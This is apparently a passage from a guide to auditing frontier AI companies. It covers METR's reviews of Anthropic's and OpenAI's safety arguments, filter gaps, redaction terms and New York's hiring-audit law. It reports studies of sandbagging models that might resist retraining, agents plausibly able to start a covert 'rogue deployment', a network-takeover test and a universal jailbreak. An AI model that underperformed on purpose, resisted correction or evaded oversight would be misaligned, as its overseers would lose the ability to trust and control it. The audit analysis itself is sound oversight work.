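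It is also uncertain whether the sandbagging game's results apply to models that sandbag naturally. The game's models had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A natural sandbagger that did reason in writing might be easier to catch. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for holding back might resist the training that restored the performance of the game's models.

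Planted flaws also cover only the problems that researchers have thought of. Liu and Yang wrote a simple program to look for three specific kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. It would have had little chance of finding an unrelated kind. An auditor who advertises a success rate should therefore state which kinds of flaw it covers, how the researchers planted them, and the rate of false alarms on clean models. If the success rate varies with the training method, as it did in *AuditBench* (from 22% to 51%), the auditor should report the whole range, because nobody knows which method produces flaws most like natural ones.

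## Checking a company's safety argument and its practices

Test results alone don't establish that a model is safe enough. Developers argue for that conclusion in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports contain similar arguments about the company as a whole. An auditor has to check whether the argument is sound and whether staff do what it depends on, such as keeping a filter switched on.

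### How to review a safety case

The auditor begins by listing the claims, including any unstated ones the company relies on. For example, a company that argues "our model can't fully automate research, so the risk from automated research is low" also assumes that partial automation would be harmless. The auditor then traces each claim to the test, record or expert judgment behind it, and may find that some claims have no evidence of their own.

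For each piece of evidence, the auditor asks whether it would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose a company claims that a filter checks all its traffic, and there is a 20% chance that the claim is false. If a written policy requiring the filter exists at 95% of companies where the claim is true and 90% of those where it is false, finding the policy lowers the chance that the claim is false only to about 19%. If the number of requests the model served matches the number the filter checked in 90% of true cases and 10% of false ones, finding a match instead lowers that chance to about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show why an auditor can learn more from one well-chosen count than from many written policies.

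Finally, the auditor rates each disagreement by whether it changes the conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sorts problems into three grades. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is likely to change the main conclusion.

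Reviewing a company's argument is quicker than building a new one, but the company decides which risks and evidence the argument covers. An auditor can avoid this limit by assessing the risk independently, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company worries that AI could speed up science enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could use new technology to take control.

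Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because the model could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and concluded that the model could not automate those either.

Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to the first step. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and the company had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The test therefore could not rule out equivalence, though it did not prove it either.

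Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

### What METR found in the survey

METR obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show whether staff thought the risk was negligible or close to 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff enter any percentage.

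Five of the 16 participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, any corrections were likely to make the result more reassuring. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It rated the problem as minor.

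One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. Its published statement about the participants was therefore inaccurate. Anthropic could have accurately said that fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, some after follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

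The survey's wording may also have influenced how staff answered. The survey began with a statement that it was a main input for deciding whether the model belonged in a stricter safety category, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If the fifteen who answered had been a random sample, up to 18% of similar staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. More participants would narrow that range but would not make the answers reliable if staff are poor judges of the question. METR suspected that they are, based on its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

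METR also questioned the reasoning that led from the survey to the conclusion. Research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR thought AI research was probably an early warning for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue this explicitly.

| Claim (shortened) | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
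|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| This would hold even if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it will need fuller risk reports | Sufficient | Yes |

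METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) also agreed with the company but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

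When a model is unreleased or used only internally, an auditor has no evidence from public use and has to rely much more on the company's argument, including any weak parts.

The outside evidence also affected METR's grades. METR defined a critical issue as one that would make it disagree with the conclusion, and since it agreed, it found none. Without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of the same flaws as critical. A reader who looked only for critical issues could therefore think the argument was sound. Auditors should give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is right and whether the company's evidence supports it, as METR did.

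### Two versions and a veto

METR began the review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement to its report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April. It published both versions on 8 May. Neither the review nor Anthropic's report applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

The original version judged Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections. METR expected the company to disclose that one participant had never directly answered the survey question, and to specify that the question had allowed only for "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving out "modest", because people who doubt that modest improvements would be enough might still think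 that large ones would be.

METR removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated version and advised readers to use the original. That was good advice, because the updated version's summary says that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. A company deserves credit for correcting an error, but readers should still be able to see that an outsider had to point it out.

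The updated review records what METR expected Anthropic to do, but doesn't prove that Anthropic did it. METR's list of publications up to early November contains no follow-up confirming the two corrections. METR had promised another review only if Anthropic made changes that materially affected METR's opinions. An auditor should set a date to compare the old and new texts, then publish which corrections the company made.

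Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. It didn't use this power or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften criticism to avoid a veto. METR wants companies in future reviews to have only the power to redact sensitive information.

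Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to help keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) urged it to do so next time.

### From a survey to internal records

METR had also recommended better sources of evidence than surveys, such as records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and how much it spends on AI research. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR both kinds of data for its review of the August report. The evidence also included scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's description, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

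With this evidence, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times. METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter review could have reached a different conclusion.

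In August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. That figure does not contradict METR's estimate, which was for a later date and measured improvement in models rather than the speed of research. But METR also compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

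### What OpenAI adopted from METR's advice

Auditors can have more influence if they review a company's methods before it releases the model. In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI noted that attackers could retrain such a model for harm, and that it could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. It therefore tried retraining the model for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether the retrained model would reach OpenAI's "High" danger level.

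METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the methods for these experiments. OpenAI limited recommendations to those that were relevant to catastrophic risk and achievable within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR counted eight that OpenAI had implemented, including five of the urgent ones. OpenAI counted nine, possibly because it included the sixth urgent one, which METR considered only partly addressed.

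Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. It could matter a lot to whether a model counted as "High", because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert scores. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to overestimate models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data and published results for a version of the model trained not to refuse, which helped readers tell whether the model had failed a task or declined it.

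OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It first told METR that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore confirm that the tests had improved, but not what result would have changed OpenAI's decision.

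A simple count of adopted recommendations would hide this, because it gives the missing criteria the same weight as a minor extra test. Auditors should list each important recommendation, what the company did about it and any reason it gave for refusing.

METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments while it could still improve them, but its official review of Anthropic's argument began after Anthropic had published it. The Anthropic review had the advantage of evidence from public use. For a model with downloadable weights, though, waiting for that evidence would mean discovering any problem too late to withdraw the model.

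### Was the safeguard running?

A sound argument can still fail if staff don't follow the practices it relies on. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its listed safeguards included filters on its more capable models and manual vetting of users exempt from the filters. METR did not review that part of the report.

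The filters were off for contractors at the time, as Anthropic disclosed in August. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the about 50,000 people who had access to the unfiltered models. The Next Web reports that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An auditor who read the filter logs would have seen no sign of trouble whether or not Anthropic's claim was true, because the logs left out the unfiltered conversations.

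To catch such a gap, an auditor could compare the number of requests the models served with the number the filters checked. The contractors' 133 million exchanges over eleven months come to about 400,000 a day. If a company handled 100 million requests a day, these exchanges would be 0.4% of the total and easy to miss. The auditor should therefore make the comparison separately for each route to the models, such as the public app, the service for programmers and the contractor platforms. The auditor could also test every route by sending a harmless phrase that the filters should block.

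Reviewing the written argument would probably not have been enough, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms when it wrote the February report. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also searched the old conversations for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

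This is reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at a vendor. So an attacker's conversations could be among the red-teaming transcripts that staff didn't read. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 that Claude had flagged, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Reading all 378 would have shown how many were. An auditor would also want to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many concerning ones Claude had missed.

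Anthropic considered the gap very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which the company has since extended.

### Approvals, exceptions and incidents

To check release approvals, the auditor should sample from everything the company put into use, including internal models and changes to filters, because the approval files cover only the models that went through the approval process. For each item, the auditor can look for the approval and check whether the company met any conditions attached.

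The auditor should also look for objections. Claude had access to internal messages and documents when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. It wrote that the decision to raise the risk rating for misalignment "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An auditor could read the objections and check whether anyone had answered them.

The auditor needs a list of everyone exempt from a safeguard, including who approved each exemption, why, and when it ends. The auditor should compare this list with the settings on the live systems. If exemptions had expired automatically after 30 days, someone at Anthropic would have had to renew the contractors' exemption about eleven times.

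An incident log should record how the company discovered each incident. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to find that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and used the models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was exposed without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not caught it before the tip.

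Auditors can estimate how many incidents are missing from the log if the company has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose automated monitors found 20 incidents, staff reported 15, and five appear in both groups. The monitors caught a third of the incidents that staff reported. If they also caught a third of all incidents, there were about 60 in total, and the company has found 30 of them. The true total is probably higher if both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases.

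Interviews are more useful when staff show the auditor what they do instead of describing the policy. For example, an engineer could open the most recent alarm from a monitor and go through what happened next. The auditor could also interview several people separately and ask each of them who is allowed to switch off a filter. If they give different answers, staff probably aren't following a single procedure.

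A company's written answers can also help, although they are still its own statements. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI completed an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the test and monitoring results were not misleading.

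## What the audit report must disclose

Most people who rely on an audit will see only the auditor's report. To judge its conclusion, they need to know what the auditor checked, how thoroughly, and whether the company influenced the report's wording. Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table divides these headings into smaller items and adds others that affect how far a reader can trust the rest of the report.

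| Item | What to state | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim and version** | Exact wording; model, filters and settings | The result covers every product |
| **Dates** | When the auditor tested; which period the records cover | The result is current |
| **Criteria** | The standard and who wrote it | The standard was demanding |
| **Access** | What the auditor asked for, got and was refused | The auditor saw everything relevant |
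| **Methods and effort** | Tests, hours, skills and computing power | A short search was thorough |
| **Results** | Every planned test, including failures and abandoned runs | The favourable results are typical |
| **Level of assurance** | The AAL and what the auditor took on trust | The auditor would have caught deception |
| **Limitations** | Each weakness and which way it could shift the result | The test closely matched real use |
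| **Money and ties** | Fees, free computing, shares and other business | The auditor had nothing to lose |
| **Publication rights** | Who could edit, delay or block the text, and what they changed | The auditor chose every word |
| **Expiry** | Changes that would end or suspend the conclusion | The conclusion still holds after an update |

### How a true report can mislead

Suppose an auditor publishes this invented report:

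> The auditors spent 40 hours attacking the biology filters on the company's chatbot, and no attack succeeded. The company answered every question the auditors asked. The auditors conclude that the chatbot's filters met the company's safety standard.

Every sentence could be true, and most readers would take the product to be safe. A complete report on the same audit might read:

> The auditors examined the company's claim that its biology filters stop novices who use published jailbreaks. The company wrote this standard. Between 5 and 9 October 2026, two auditors spent 40 hours attacking release 11 of the filters on the chatbot, which runs version 4.2 of the model, and no attack succeeded. They spent another 10 hours attacking the same release on the company's service for programmers, and one attack succeeded. On 20 October, the company installed release 12, which it says blocks that attack.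 The auditors have not tested release 12. The company refused to provide its list of users exempt from the filters, citing privacy, so the auditors could not check whether the filters were on for everyone. This was an AAL-1 audit, and the auditors relied on the company's statement that customers had the same filters as the auditors. The company paid them $400,000. It could remove confidential details from the report but could not change the conclusions, and it removed only the wording of the successful attack. The auditors conclude that release 11 met the standard on the chatbot and failed it on the service for programmers. Neither conclusion has applied to the live product since 20 October.

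Once the omitted version and dates are added back to the report, readers can see that nobody has tested the current filters. The list of requests the company refused also matters, because the company could answer every question and still withhold the record that would refute its claim.

An auditor's actual conclusions can also mislead when people repeat only some of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A headline that gave only the first finding would be accurate, but its readers wouldn't learn that the models may have crossed the threshold.

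Leaving out uncertainty can have a similar effect. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could reasonably have thought the speedup was much further below two.

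### Reporting a setup error

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether OpenAI's models could take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

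A report that gives results only for completed runs could leave out many abandoned ones, so readers need the counts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure gives GPT-6 Astra a success rate of 92%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

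AISI also disclosed that it had mistakenly given the models a head start. The models had no login details, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is strong evidence of what the models could do once inside a similar network, but weaker evidence that they could get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

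Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. But AISI also noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. These details are much more useful than a general warning that tests are imperfect, because a reader can tell which way each limitation might shift the result.

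### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI.

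METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections, but they had no right to approve the report. METR had previously needed companies' approval for some of its evaluation reports, so this arrangement made it more independent.

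According to the redaction statement at the top of the report, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. But METR decided what counted as important, and it flagged a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant. It did not mark where companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies with bad results have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. The published report would show problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten. The report could warn readers about this by stating that two companies had withdrawn, even without naming them.

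Letting companies withdraw silently can also be unfair to companies that did nothing wrong. METR says on its website that it has piloted frontier risk assessments with Amazon, but Amazon does not appear in the four-company report. Amazon may have taken part in a different pilot, but outsiders can't rule out that it withdrew from this one. A full list of the companies that joined would settle the question.

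METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. This was partly why it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the absence of criticism of a particular company is not good evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

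These admissions appeared in a footnote to the executive summary. METR's later progress report to its supporters, covering March to June, called the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind and mentioned neither the exit option nor the effect of working relationships. Busy readers often see only a summary, so auditors should put the terms of publication next to the conclusion wherever it appears.

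METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its home page showed no second four-company report on 5 December, and its *Updates* included none as of 23 November. METR may still be working on one. If it again lets companies withdraw without public disclosure, outsiders may never learn whether any did.

### What a redaction statement should contain

Three METR publications from 2026 show how much the terms can vary, even for one evaluator.

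| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main evidence** | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, staff interviews |
| **Company's power over the text** | Could withhold its non-public facts or withdraw silently | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
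| **What the company removed** | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of these documents' quality. The October review has fewer than the November assessment because its reviewers saw much less, so the company had little to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. The November assessment drew on far better evidence, although outsiders can check less of it.

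A redaction statement should describe the kind of information removed, who asked for its removal and why, and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The auditor should also state whether the missing evidence was favourable or unfavourable to the company. If a company removes ten facts and nine of them are unfavourable, the public version will be too reassuring even if there was a good reason for each removal.

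A report can also omit evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that readers could not see. An auditor should list such evidence along with any redactions.

Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they contain, according to Reuters. A public objection hurts the company's credibility to some extent, so the prospect of one should discourage the least justified redactions. Someone with access to the withheld passage would still have to decide whether the redaction was justified.

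### Who should see the full evidence

Some secrecy protects the public, since an audit report could reveal a working jailbreak or an unfixed security flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information.

Commercial secrets are harder to judge, because the same facts may be central to the risk. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This argument has some force if faster progress is the danger, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in staying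 ahead of its competitors.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify cleanly, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. If an evaluator published only its verdict, outsiders would struggle to notice if it had been careless or too friendly. The November assessment fell short of this standard, and METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

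Giving different readers different versions can partly meet both concerns. Brundage and colleagues propose a summarised or redacted report for outsiders and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The auditor should send the full report directly to the board, since managers might otherwise soften bad news about their own decisions. A regulator or second auditor could compare the two versions and publicly confirm that the short one fairly represents the full one. The public version should still contain every item in the table at the start of this section, because a company can disclose that it refused access, or that an attack succeeded, without revealing dangerous details.

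### Correcting facts without changing conclusions

Auditors make mistakes, and a company is often the first to spot them. In the earlier example, a strong auditor examined 1,000 claims, correctly faulted 171 false ones and wrongly faulted 80 true ones. Suppose companies can send evidence of factual errors before publication, and this corrects 60 of the 80 wrong findings. The share of adverse reports that are mistaken then falls from about 32% to about 10%.

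If the companies also used these discussions to talk the auditor out of a tenth of the correct findings, another 17 false claims would pass, and the chance that a passed claim is false would rise from 3.6% to 5.6%. The auditor can limit this by giving the company a fixed period, such as ten working days, to submit written corrections with evidence. The auditor alone should decide which to accept, and should publish a list of the changes that affected a finding. If the company still disagrees, it can publish a reply alongside the report.

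Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and had not changed any conclusions. This is helpful, but readers have to trust that the changes were minor. If the auditor publishes both versions and lists the differences, as METR did in May, readers can judge the changes for themselves.

### Reporting templates

Readers may not notice when a report omits information about access or funding. A template makes the gap obvious, because the auditor has to fill in the heading or leave it blank. A template also makes reports on different companies easier to compare.

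METR has contributed to two evaluation standards, STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. STREAM, published in 2025, sets out how developers should report test results in documents such as system cards, and it began with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions, and it includes a short template. An auditor could use it for the testing sections of a report. A full audit report would also need headings for records the company refused to provide, checks on company procedures and the company's power over the text.

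Templates can encourage box-ticking. An auditor could write "access was appropriate" under the right heading without telling the reader what access they had. Asking for specific facts makes this harder. For example, a template could require the number of records the auditor requested, the number they received and the reason for each refusal. It could also require auditors to choose between "none", "not checked" and "withheld" instead of leaving an item blank, since a blank could mean any of the three.

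### When a conclusion should expire

In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of harmful request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's finding therefore applied to the safeguards before OpenAI changed them, and could not show whether the new ones were better.

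Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Different changes affect different claims:

| Change | Conclusions to suspend |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model weights | What the model can do and how it behaves |
| New, loosened or removed filters | Whether the safeguards work |
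| New tools, permissions or internet access | What the model can do as an agent; whether the company can contain it |
| New exemptions or groups of users | Who can use the model without safeguards |
| A newly published attack or a better way to draw out abilities | Whether the safeguards work; whether the model lacks an ability |
| A serious incident or a falsified record | Anything that relied on the safeguard or record involved |

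A conclusion can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. A model that failed a dangerous task in June might succeed in December because somebody has written better software to guide it. Conclusions about abilities and safeguards should therefore also have an expiry date. A conclusion that the company monitored every training run from June to November does not expire in this way, though new evidence could refute it. It also does not show that the company kept monitoring in December.

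Developers update their products so often that they would never have a valid audit if each update suspended all its conclusions, but ignoring small changes is also risky. Suppose a company makes ten changes a month, and each has a 1% chance of making an audited claim false. After six months, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of them has done so. If an automatic test after each change catches 90% of these failures, the chance that one has gone unnoticed falls to about 6%. The auditor could let the conclusion stand after minor changes that pass the test and require a new review after major ones. A company can also word a claim to cover later models, as Anthropic did with the sabotage claim in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

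Readers also need to know when a conclusion no longer holds. Under International Standard on Auditing 560, a financial auditor who learns of a fact that would have changed a published report must raise it with the company. If the company does nothing, the auditor must try to stop people relying on the report. An auditor of AI systems could keep a public page that marks each conclusion as current, suspended or withdrawn, with the date and reason. The contract should require the company to report relevant changes within a few days, and the auditor should periodically compare the live product with the audited version in case the company fails to report a change.

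## How earlier audit laws worked in practice

New York City and the European Union require companies to get outside audits and publish the results. New York's law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The EU's law covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audits in late 2024. Researchers can now compare what auditors did with what these laws were meant to achieve.

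### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that screens job applicants with automated software to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains. If the software recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.6. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If the software gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

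In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 often prompts a closer look at possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio does not measure whether the software picks good employees, so a lottery would score close to a perfect 1. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

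Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because selection rates for small groups are unreliable. In a group of 19 applicants with a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone could produce a rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. But the exclusion can hide how software treats the smallest groups year after year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found that published audits omitted a fifth of impact ratios under this rule, and most of the omissions concerned indigenous groups. Combining several years of data would often give a usable figure.

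Employers that use the same vendor's software may also pool their data. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the software recommends half of the men at all ten. It also recommends half of the women at nine of them, but only a quarter at the tenth. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5, yet it could post the pooled ratio of 0.95.

### Why a missing audit proves little

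In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 the law covered, so these figures are not compliance rates. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if only 20 of the companies used covered software, but 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

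Employers largely decide whether they are covered. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 40%, an interview at 40% and a written test at 20% could argue that it is exempt, because the score does not outweigh the interview. Moving one percentage point from the interview to the score would bring the same software under the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

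In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help somebody sue them. Low ratios were therefore probably missing from the sample, but Wright and colleagues could not prove this, and the published tools might instead have been fairer than average.

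The study was also an early snapshot, and its sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Other parts of the job market may differ.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's office examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

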